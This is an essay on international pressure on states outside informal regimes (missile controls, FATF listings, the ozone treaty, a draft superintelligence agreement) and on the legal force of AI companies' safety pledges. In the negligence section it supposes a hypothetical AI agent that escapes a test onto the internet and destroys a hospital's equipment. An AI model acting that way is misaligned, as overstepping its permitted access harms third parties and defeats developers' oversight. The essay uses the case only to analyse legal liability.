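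Any government can apply the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines without joining, and the members encourage this. A non-member that commits to applying them is called an adherent. The regime set up an official procedure for adherence in 2014, but only three states had used it when SIPRI (2022), a Swedish institute that studies armaments, reviewed the regime. *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, by the American non-profit NTI, now lists four recognised adherents: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. It lists Israel, Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia as adhering less formally.

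Adherents have no vote, and the members decide everything by consensus, including whom to admit. SIPRI describes the members as deadlocked over admissions. Even membership does not give a government the right to buy missile technology from the other members. American law has provided the main reward for adherence.

### What American law offers an adherent

In 1990 Congress passed sanctions against foreign companies and other persons that knowingly help a country outside the regime build missiles. The U.S. Code sets out these sanctions in *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*. If an exporter supplies Category II items, the President must refuse it missile-related government contracts and export licences for two years. For Category I items, he must refuse it all federal contracts and all licences for American military goods for at least two years. If the exports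 substantially helped a missile programme, he must also ban imports of the exporter's products. He can waive the sanctions if he considers this essential to national security.

An adherent's exporters are mostly exempt from the sanctions, which generally do not apply if the adherent's own law authorised the export or if the buyer is in an adherent country. If the adherent prosecutes the exporter, the President can lift the sanctions after certifying to Congress that the prosecution is comprehensive and satisfies the United States.

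But to qualify for this exemption, a government must do more than announce that it follows the guidelines. Under the definition reproduced with the U.S. Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents*, an adherent either participates in the regime or controls missile technology to the regime's standards under an international understanding with the United States. The regime's own list of adherents can therefore include countries that American law does not treat as adherents, and omit countries that it does.

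Congress tightened the definition in 1999. Under any understanding concluded after 1 January 2000, the other country must specifically agree not to supply missile programmes in non-adherent countries, or accept that the United States may still sanction its exporters. When the United States accepts a new adherent, the President must send Congress the text of the understanding. A separate intelligence report must cover any credible sign that the country made forbidden transfers in the previous two years.

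The United States thus recognises an outsider's compliance, but the statute places no duty on the outsider's government. It does put unusual pressure on China, because for countries with "non-market economies" the U.S. Code defines a sanctionable "person" to include government activities affecting electronics, space systems and military aircraft. Several Chinese industries could therefore lose their American licences over one state company's missile sale.

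### China's promises and Pakistan's missiles

China made its promises while the United States was imposing or threatening sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan.

| Date | What China undertook | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to February 1992 | To observe the regime's guidelines and parameters, first orally and then in a letter to Secretary of State James Baker. | Lifted sanctions it had imposed in June 1991. |
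| October 1994 | In a joint statement, not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. | Lifted sanctions it had imposed in August 1993. |
| November 2000 | China said it had no intention of helping any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and would publish export controls. | Waived sanctions for past transfers and agreed to resume work on licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets. |

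China and the United States first disagreed about how to measure a missile's range. China sold Pakistan equipment for the M-11, which had a stated range of just under 300 kilometres, and maintained that the missile fell outside the guidelines. American officials replied that the stated range assumed a payload of about 800 kilograms. With only 500 kilograms on board, the M-11 could fly beyond the 300-kilometre limit. The 1994 statement settled this point in favour of the United States by using the words "inherently capable".

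The two governments also disagreed about which rules China had accepted. China made its first promise before the members extended the guidelines in 1992, and American analysts generally understood that promise to cover only the original version. China had also not accepted the annex, the regime's list of controlled parts and materials. Chinese companies could therefore sell components to Pakistan while Beijing claimed to be keeping its promise. An informal group can revise its rules at any meeting, and an outsider's earlier promise does not automatically cover the revisions.

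Another argument followed the 2000 statement. In September 2001 the United States sanctioned a Chinese company for supplying missile parts to Pakistan. Chinese officials denied the charge. The two sides also disagreed over whether the new promise covered contracts signed before November 2000, which the statement left unclear.

Of these texts, the 1994 joint statement is the most likely to have created a legal duty. The two foreign ministers signed it, it set a measurable limit, and each side gave something in return. But neither government called it a treaty, and when the United States later accused Chinese companies, it applied its own sanctions law instead of claiming reparation for a breach. The 2000 statement is weaker evidence of a duty, because a government that says it has "no intention" of doing something is describing its present policy.

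The pressure had some effect. China appears to have stopped sending complete missiles to Pakistan in the 1990s, and in August 2002 it published export regulations with a control list much like the regime's. American officials say Chinese companies continued to sell components, and in September 2024 the United States again imposed sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme. China says such sanctions have no basis in international law.

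China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members could not agree to admit it. It was still not on the membership list in August 2026, and NTI does not count it among the adherents. The members have also loosened their own practice. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would review exports of large drones as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft, although the guidelines class many such drones with rockets. Because the United States no longer presumes that it should refuse these exports, it is in a weaker position to hold China to the guidelines.

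### Israel and India

Israel announced in October 1991 that it would abide by the guidelines. American intelligence had found that Israeli companies were helping South Africa with missiles, which exposed the companies to the new sanctions. President George H. W. Bush waived the sanctions for the Israeli companies but imposed them on the South African arms company. Israel then wrote the controls into its own law. The US Commerce Department's *Missile Technology* (2001) still listed Israel as a unilateral adherent, along with Romania and South Korea.

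India took longer to adhere and received more in return. The United States sanctioned India's space agency in 1992 for buying rocket engine technology from Russia, and India regarded the regime as a cartel that kept poorer countries from developing. In a joint statement with the United States in July 2005, India promised to align its export controls with the missile guidelines and adhere to them. Congress made this one of the conditions for civil nuclear trade with India. India formally notified the regime of its adherence in September 2008, and the nuclear agreement with the United States took effect that year.

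In 2011 the United States removed several Indian space and defence bodies from a trade blacklist. India joined the regime as a full member in June 2016, after applying its guidelines for almost eight years without a vote on them.

Membership seems to have had practical value even though it confers no right to technology. The MTCR says its guidelines treat exports to members and non-members alike. But BrahMos, a cruise missile that India builds with Russia, had a stated range of 290 kilometres while India was outside the regime. In 2017, after India had joined, the partners tested a version with a much longer range. Russia, a member since 1995, evidently felt freer to cooperate with another member.

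All three governments tied their promises to something they wanted from the United States. The reward was clearest for India, which could see that adherence might lead to nuclear trade and then to membership. China took some of the same steps but was not admitted.

### Blacklisting by the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and it now has 40 members, including two regional organisations. Under its 40 recommendations, governments should, for example, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The recommendations are not a treaty, and the group's founding mandate creates no legal rights or obligations. In 2005 the UN Security Council strongly urged all states to implement the recommendations but did not require them to.

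The group first used a blacklist against outsiders in June 2000, when it named 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including Israel, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. None was a member in its own right. The group added eight more in 2001. Its members told their banks to take special care with customers and transactions from these places, and threatened further measures against governments that did not change their laws.

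The Philippines passed its first law against money laundering in September 2001, a day before the group's deadline. Nauru, a Pacific island state that had licensed hundreds of banks with no offices there, did too little, so the members imposed financial restrictions on it in December 2001. The group called these "countermeasures", but its use of the term does not imply that Nauru had broken international law. The last country came off this list in 2006.

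The present procedure is more regular and also applies to members:

1. Officials from other countries evaluate a government's laws and how well they work, and the results are public.
2. A poor result sends the country to a review group. In the round that began in 2014, failing marks on 20 of the 40 recommendations were enough. So was a refusal to take part.
3. The country usually has a year to correct the main faults.
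4. If serious faults remain, the group negotiates an action plan with deadlines. Once the government commits itself to the plan, the group puts the country on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.
5. The government reports its progress, usually three times a year. When it has completed the plan, inspectors visit, and the group decides whether to remove the country from the list.
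6. If the government makes too little progress on serious faults, the group can move the country to its "black list" and call on all states to apply stricter checks or financial restrictions.

Pakistan, which is not a member, went through steps 4 and 5 between 2018 and 2022. It had to complete 34 actions under two plans, including prosecuting people who financed terrorism. Its government had no legal duty to the group to complete them, but it was short of foreign money and wanted to leave the list.

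Banks in other countries must act on the black list. If the group blacklists country C, country B's financial regulator orders B's banks to investigate customers from C more closely, and a bank that disobeys can lose its licence. The bank then passes the extra cost on to C's exporters, or closes their accounts because the business is no longer worth the extra work. The group does not call for stricter checks on all customers from a grey-listed country, but banks may apply them anyway.

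Economists disagree about how much a listing costs. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to choose control variables from a large set of economic and political data, to compare listed countries with otherwise similar ones. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, and foreign direct investment alone by 3.0% of GDP.

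Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found smaller effects in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, which examined records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change, and there was little sign of an effect on trade.

Both results could be true, since a country could lose a few very large investments without much change in its number of payments. But 7.6% of GDP is a lot to attribute to a public list. Countries often land on the grey list when their institutions are already in trouble, and investors may be reacting to that trouble. Even the smaller estimate would worry a finance minister, and governments have worked hard to get off the list while the size of the effect remains uncertain.

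### Trade with outsiders under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a binding treaty that requires its parties to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 4 also requires them to ban trade in these chemicals with states that have not joined. The import ban took effect in 1990, and an amendment added an export ban from 1993. Parties also had to restrict imports of certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

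These rules stopped factories from moving to a country outside the treaty and selling back to its members. They also put pressure on countries to join, since those that stayed outside could lose their foreign suppliers of refrigerants or their foreign customers for cooling equipment.

Article 4 also contains an exemption that lets parties trade with a non-party if their meeting determines that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and trade rules, and if it has submitted data to show this. In 1992 the parties applied this provision to Colombia, which joined the following year. An outsider could thus earn recognition by submitting data that satisfied the parties, without accepting the treaty as law, but it would lose the exemption if it stopped complying.

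The exemption was not especially generous, because it referred to the treaty's main schedule of reductions, while developing countries that joined could delay those reductions by ten years. From 1990 they could also get money from a fund that the richer parties paid for. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. The threat of losing trade probably influenced them, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the money. Every UN member state has now joined, so the rule no longer applies to any of them.

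### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose using this kind of pressure for AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They intend their draft to be a treaty, but no government has adopted it, and they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

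The parties would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, slightly below the amount used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

Several clauses are aimed at states that do not join:

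- Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.
- Parties presume that they will refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to anyone in a non-party state. Other advanced chips need authorisation too. This would cover many ordinary electronics, because "advanced" includes the 28-nanometre manufacturing process and everything newer.
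- Parties may take "protective actions" against any state, including a non-party, on credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence. These could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres.
- A party that withdraws must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Parties can still take protective actions against it afterwards.

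Under the draft, outsiders could by default still rent monitored chips inside party states over the internet, though Scher and colleagues say the parties could ban this too. In a post about states that do not join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes to attract them with access to the coalition's computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries. Those that stay out could face bans on their AI services.

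Suppose C has not joined and starts a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the limit. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt to create superintelligence. C might say it is building a model for medical research, but the parties would presume otherwise. They would normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. If these failed, or if there was no time, A could disable C's data centre. A would have to announce the purpose of the attack publicly, and the coalition's council would review the attack afterwards.

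The draft has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's exemption, but Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could adhere to it without joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan says it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. The presumption against selling chips to outsiders could allow exceptions, but the draft's first article reserves the chips for parties.

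A clause modelled on the Montreal Protocol would fix this. An outsider that declared its chip clusters, admitted inspectors and stayed below the training limits would receive chips on the same terms as a party. The protocol's parties could check a country's data against figures from the few companies that made the ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI agreement would need inspections as well as data, because a list of chips does not show what anyone is using them for.

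### Pressure and legal obligation

The Vienna Convention's rule on non-parties means that C would have no duties under the draft agreement unless it accepted them in writing. The other parties could still refuse to sell it chips. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it to. Most of the pressure described here is therefore retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful. An export ban could breach a trade agreement with C, in which case the parties would probably rely on that trade agreement's national security exception.

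| Arrangement | What an outsider may lose | How it can avoid the loss | Its legal duty under the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile regime | American contracts and licences for its exporters | An understanding with the United States and adequate export controls | None, unless its own undertaking was meant to bind |
| Financial Action Task Force | Easy access to foreign banks and investors | Completing an agreed action plan | None |
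| Montreal Protocol | Trade in the controlled chemicals and some products | Joining, or proving full compliance with data | None |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Advanced chips, and possibly its data centres | Joining | None |

States outside an informal group may have similar duties from other sources. In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could help terrorists and other private groups obtain weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them. The MTCR points out that applying its guidelines helps governments meet this obligation. Resolution 1540 therefore requires China to have some controls on missile exports, whatever it promised Baker.

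Protective actions, unlike refusals to sell chips, may involve force, which the UN Charter forbids against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Parties to the draft would agree not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression, but they cannot waive C's rights. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first to stop an imminent attack, but a training run that might eventually lead to a dangerous system is far from imminent attack.

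Scher and colleagues argue that the danger would develop too quickly for states to wait, and that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. If they are right about the danger, this is a powerful moral argument for acting early, but it does not change the law. A government that accepted the argument could also use it to justify attacking a rival merely for being ahead in AI. The lawful route would be a Security Council resolution. Chinese and American support would make one possible, but Britain, France and Russia could each veto it.

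### The objection that outsiders had no say

Critics of these groups usually complain that a few powerful states write the rules and punish everyone else for breaking them. Small countries said this about the blacklist of 2000, whose targets had no vote on the criteria or the list. Several also suspected that rich members with large financial centres wanted to weaken their competitors. The International Monetary Fund objected to the method too, and in 2002 the task force suspended new rounds of blacklisting while the Fund and the World Bank tried more cooperative assessments.

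Supporters can reply that outsiders keep their legal freedom, and that members decide only what their own banks and exporters may do. They can add that money laundering, missiles and ozone loss harm people who had no say in what the outsider was doing, and that a country should not be able to profit from other countries' restraint by refusing to join. The groups have also answered some of the complaints. The task force has put some of its own members on its lists, including Turkey and South Africa, and India now votes on the missile guidelines.

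This reply is strongest when outsiders can comply at a reasonable cost and the same rules apply to everyone. It is much weaker when staying outside means losing access to the world's banks, because a government that is legally free to refuse then has little real choice. The ozone treaty handled this better than the other two because it paid poorer countries to comply and let outsiders prove that they had complied.

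The draft superintelligence agreement strengthens the objection. Its executive council would initially consist only of the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision. They could amend the agreement by themselves, so other governments would have little say even if they joined. Parties could also keep using powerful models trained before the ban, which would most benefit the two countries that lead the field.

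Scher and colleagues answer that the council reflects where the power lies, and that a small body can act quickly. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a council of 15 with ten elected seats, and a conference in which every party has one vote. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two other members of MIRI, and contains the same clause denying chips to outsiders. Joining under this draft would give a government a real vote, which makes it easier to justify penalties for staying out. But it would be harder to get the United States and China to accept such a council, and without them there may be no agreement.

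### When pressure on outsiders works

Members have leverage when they control something that outsiders need and cannot soon get elsewhere. The task force has this leverage because its members include the main financial centres, and few countries can trade without the banks there. In the 1990s the United States had some leverage over China because Chinese rocket companies wanted to launch American-made satellites. After Congress tightened controls on satellite exports in the late 1990s, China had less of this business to lose, and so less reason to make concessions to keep it.

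Advanced AI chips are an unusually good example of a scarce input. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips use. A coalition that included these companies' governments could cut off the supply to nearly everyone else.

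The suppliers also have to stay together. If the Netherlands or South Korea left the coalition, an outsider could buy from it, and the remaining members would lose sales without slowing anyone down. The largest difficulty is China, which is developing its own chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies were all inside. The same pressure is much less certain to work on China, the outsider that matters most to an American-led agreement.

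An outsider must also have something to gain by complying. The task force tells a listed government what to change, and the ozone treaty specified which data outsiders had to submit. The United States keeps many advanced chips from China but has not offered to sell them in return for any particular safety measure. The restrictions may slow China's progress, but they give it no reason to test its models or report incidents.

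Controlling chips will probably become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> in four years, barely above the level at which the draft requires approval. The draft would restrict research to stop this trend, but the restriction would not bind researchers in states outside the agreement.

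## Safety pledges by AI companies and the companies that did not sign

Most of the leading AI developers have signed a public pledge about safety. In May 2024 an international group of companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Chinese companies signed their own commitments that December, and on 29 September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. None of these pledges binds a company under international law. Domestic law, however, can hold a company to a pledge it signed, and sometimes holds companies that signed nothing to much the same standard.

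### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies initially agreed to the Seoul text, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Zhipu, a start-up, was the only Chinese company among them. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the text of the pledge as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised that before the next summit, in Paris, it would publish a framework for managing severe risks from its most capable models. In it, the company must set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep its models below them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. If no precaution can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or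 deploy a model or system at all".

That is a strong promise, but each company chooses its own thresholds. It may change its approach as the science develops if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold some sensitive commercial details.

It is often hard to tell whether a company has kept its safety pledges. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague to check. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median score.

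Four developers had agreed earlier, around the time of the Bletchley summit, to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The text comes from the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, and AGORA has an English version, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The companies promise to put someone in charge of safety, have experts attack their models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and tell the public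 what the models can and cannot do. They also promise to protect their data and infrastructure and to study risks from newer systems such as agents.

Much of the wording of the Chinese commitments resembles the Seoul text. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that some of it was identical and thought that Seoul had probably inspired the commitments directly. The Chinese companies promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to have a process for reducing risks, but they do not promise to stop if a model remains too dangerous, which is the most demanding part of the Seoul text. They are more specific than the Seoul signatories about tampering with training data, encryption and open-source releases.

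The Chinese text came seven months after the Seoul commitments and does not mention them, though its signatories hope to earn "the trust of the global community". In July 2025 Chinese organisations published an expanded version, which the Chinese website Secrss (2025) reprinted in both languages. This version adds promises to guard against misuse in high-risk settings and to share experience of risk assessment with other countries, but it does not mention Seoul either.

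DeepSeek therefore adopted some of the same practices without accepting the Seoul commitments. If it never publishes a framework with thresholds, the British government can express regret but cannot accuse it of breaking a promise. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai are in a different position because they signed both texts.

The Chinese commitments may have a better chance of becoming domestic law. The think tank that led the work belongs to the industry ministry, and Singer points out that recommendations from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 preceded Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, the new regulations would also bind Chinese companies that had not signed the commitments.

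### The White House Accord of September 2026

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page Accord with President Trump. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

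Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the Accord's steps into law over time. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft.

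Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text of the Accord, but neither company signed it. Both companies therefore promised nothing under the Accord, though this does not prove that they objected to it, and both had agreed to the Seoul commitments. The Accord's opening declares that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and the law firm Crowell & Moring remarked on this breadth in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). This wording does not bind Microsoft, because the six companies that signed cannot make commitments on its behalf and Nadella did not accept the text by attending the lunch.

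The Accord had no timetable at first. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced the following dates after officials met the signatories, CNA (2026) reported:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
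- By the same day, they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, such as having an auditor by New Year. It is still undecided how independent the auditor must be and what it must examine. The dates come from a White House statement, so a company that missed one could argue that officials had overstated what it agreed to.

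| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 17 | 6 |
| Testing | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before a model's release or update | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| If the risk stays too high | No development or deployment | No promise to stop | Fix the problem, with no promise to stop |
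| Outside checks | Consider external evaluations as appropriate | "Oversight of all stakeholders" | External auditor or evaluator |
| Who receives the information | The public, with exceptions | The public | A committee of the board |

### How a pledge can bind the company that made it

The most direct way to give a pledge legal force is to pass a statute requiring companies to keep it. California did this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, much as the Seoul signatories promised to, and follow it. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can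 seek up to $1 million for each violation.

California's SB 53 applies whether or not a company has signed a pledge, so Microsoft has the same duties as Google if it trains a large enough model. The law's weakness is that each company writes the framework it must follow, and a vague framework is easy to comply with. A company can also make promises outside its framework, which the law does not automatically enforce. Anthropic, for instance, publishes a separate document to comply with SB 53, so the law does not automatically enforce everything in its voluntary safety policy.

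New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, the same deadline A and B chose in the earlier example. Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes many of the Accord's principles. If it passes, Microsoft and Amazon may have to do what the six signatories promised.

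Consumer law covers pledges more indirectly. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled the Commission's charge that it had told users their messages would disappear, when recipients could easily save them. The charge did not depend on a contract that promised deletion. An AI company would risk a similar case if it advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned, but would run much less risk if it said only that it hopes to improve its audits.

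The Commission would still have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, most of whom have probably never read the Accord. A company that openly abandons a pledge is also harder to accuse of deception than one that keeps advertising a pledge it no longer follows.

Investors must prove more, because the main American rule against securities fraud requires them to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and that this caused them a loss. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code that the company promoted. The judges regarded the code as a statement of aspirations, not a guarantee that everyone obeyed it. Courts would probably treat most of the wording in AI pledges the same way. But a listed company such as Meta or Nvidia would be making a false statement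 of fact if it told investors that its external auditor was at work when it had not hired one.

Contract law is the least promising way for the general public to enforce a pledge, because a contract normally needs an exchange and the public gives nothing in return. A customer can avoid this problem by writing the pledge into a purchase agreement. If a hospital's contract requires its AI supplier to follow the supplier's published framework, the hospital can sue if the supplier fails to do so. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and injustice would otherwise result, a rule similar to the estoppel that states invoke against each other. However, someone who only read about the Accord in a newspaper would have trouble showing reliance.

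### What a court may expect of a company that did not sign

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and two barges sank. The weather service had broadcast a warning by radio, and the tugs could have sheltered if their masters had heard it, but neither tug had a working receiver. No statute required one, and most tug owners did not supply radios to their crews.

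In 1932 a federal appeals court in New York nevertheless held the tugs' owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an industry's usual practice is often a good measure of reasonable care but is never conclusive, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. He said that courts must ultimately decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

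The case is useful for AI because it shows how industry custom affects a finding of negligence. A plaintiff can use a company's failure to follow common practice as evidence of carelessness, though not as proof. But a company that follows common practice may still be negligent if the whole industry omits an obvious precaution.

Suppose company E sells AI agents in A and has signed no pledge. During a test, one of its agents gets onto the internet and destroys a hospital's equipment. The hospital sues for negligence and must show that E owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the damage. To show what a careful developer does, the hospital could cite the Accord's promise to stop models from hacking, along with evidence that E's competitors isolate agents properly during tests. E could not defend itself merely by saying that it never signed, but it could argue that the signatories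 do not represent the industry, that a pledge is evidence of what companies intend rather than what they do, or that its own precautions were equally good.

Published safety policies would help the hospital on some points. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, compared several in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that developers typically plan to test models during training, before deployment and after it, and set conditions for halting development or deployment. A developer that released a powerful model without testing it could therefore point to few competitors that did the same. The policies would help less if E had run some tests and the hospital claimed that E should have run better ones, because developers do not share one standard for what a test must cover.

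Negligence law also has limits that no pledge can remove. It usually applies only after someone has been harmed, and many American courts refuse compensation for purely financial losses. The plaintiff must also show that the precaution the company failed to take would have prevented the accident. Plaintiffs can use a company's safety policy against it, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such policies vague.

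### The Dutch case against Shell

Dutch courts have gone further than the American court did in the tug case by using international standards to define what a company owes society. In 2019 Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell. Since the Paris Agreement does not bind Shell, Milieudefensie relied on a general rule of Dutch law that people and companies must observe an unwritten standard of care.

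In 2021 the district court in The Hague used human rights law, the goals of the Paris Agreement and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to decide what this standard required. The UN principles do not bind companies, but the court considered them a suitable guide whether or not Shell had committed to them. It ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from customers who burn its fuel.

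The appeal court overturned that order in November 2024. It still agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, as TRT World's *Hague court reverses major ruling against Shell, a blow to climate justice* describes, but found too little scientific agreement on the percentage by which a particular oil company must cut them. The judges also doubted that an order covering customers' emissions would work, because other companies could sell any fuel that Shell stopped selling.

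Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*. Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argues that the range of scientific estimates should have been used to choose a reasonable figure and did not justify choosing none. Milieudefensie and Shell exchanged their last written arguments in July, as Duurzaam Ondernemen's *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'* reports. An advocate general's advisory opinion and the judgment were still to come at that point. Milieudefensie has begun a second case to stop Shell from opening new oil and gas fields.

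By analogy, a Dutch court could consult the Seoul commitments when deciding what a careful AI developer does, even if the defendant had never agreed to them. The Shell appeal judgment suggests that the court might accept that a developer must take care to prevent severe harm, but find no agreed standard for which tests the developer should run or which results should stop a release. Climate science offers judges much more evidence, and it was still not enough to support a specific percentage by which Shell had to cut its emissions.

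Courts outside the Netherlands need not follow Dutch law, and AI pledges have no backing comparable to the Paris Agreement or human rights treaties. An AI company could also argue that withholding its model would not protect anyone because a rival would soon release a similar one. That argument would hardly excuse careless testing of a model it did release.

### Promises that depend on a competitor

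Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge now depends on what rivals do, as the nuclear limits do.

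Under the new condition, a competitor that has signed nothing can, by catching up, release Anthropic from its pledge to pause. Anthropic would also need to judge how close its rivals are, which they have a strong incentive to hide.

It is debatable whether the change is consistent with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic promised at Seoul not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, and the text contains no exception for a close race. Companies may change how they meet their commitments, but this does not clearly allow them to drop the commitment to stop. However, Anthropic sets its own thresholds and could define them by how much risk its model adds when rivals have similar models. Nobody can take the dispute to court, because the Seoul text gives no one a right to enforce it.

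On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI then agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

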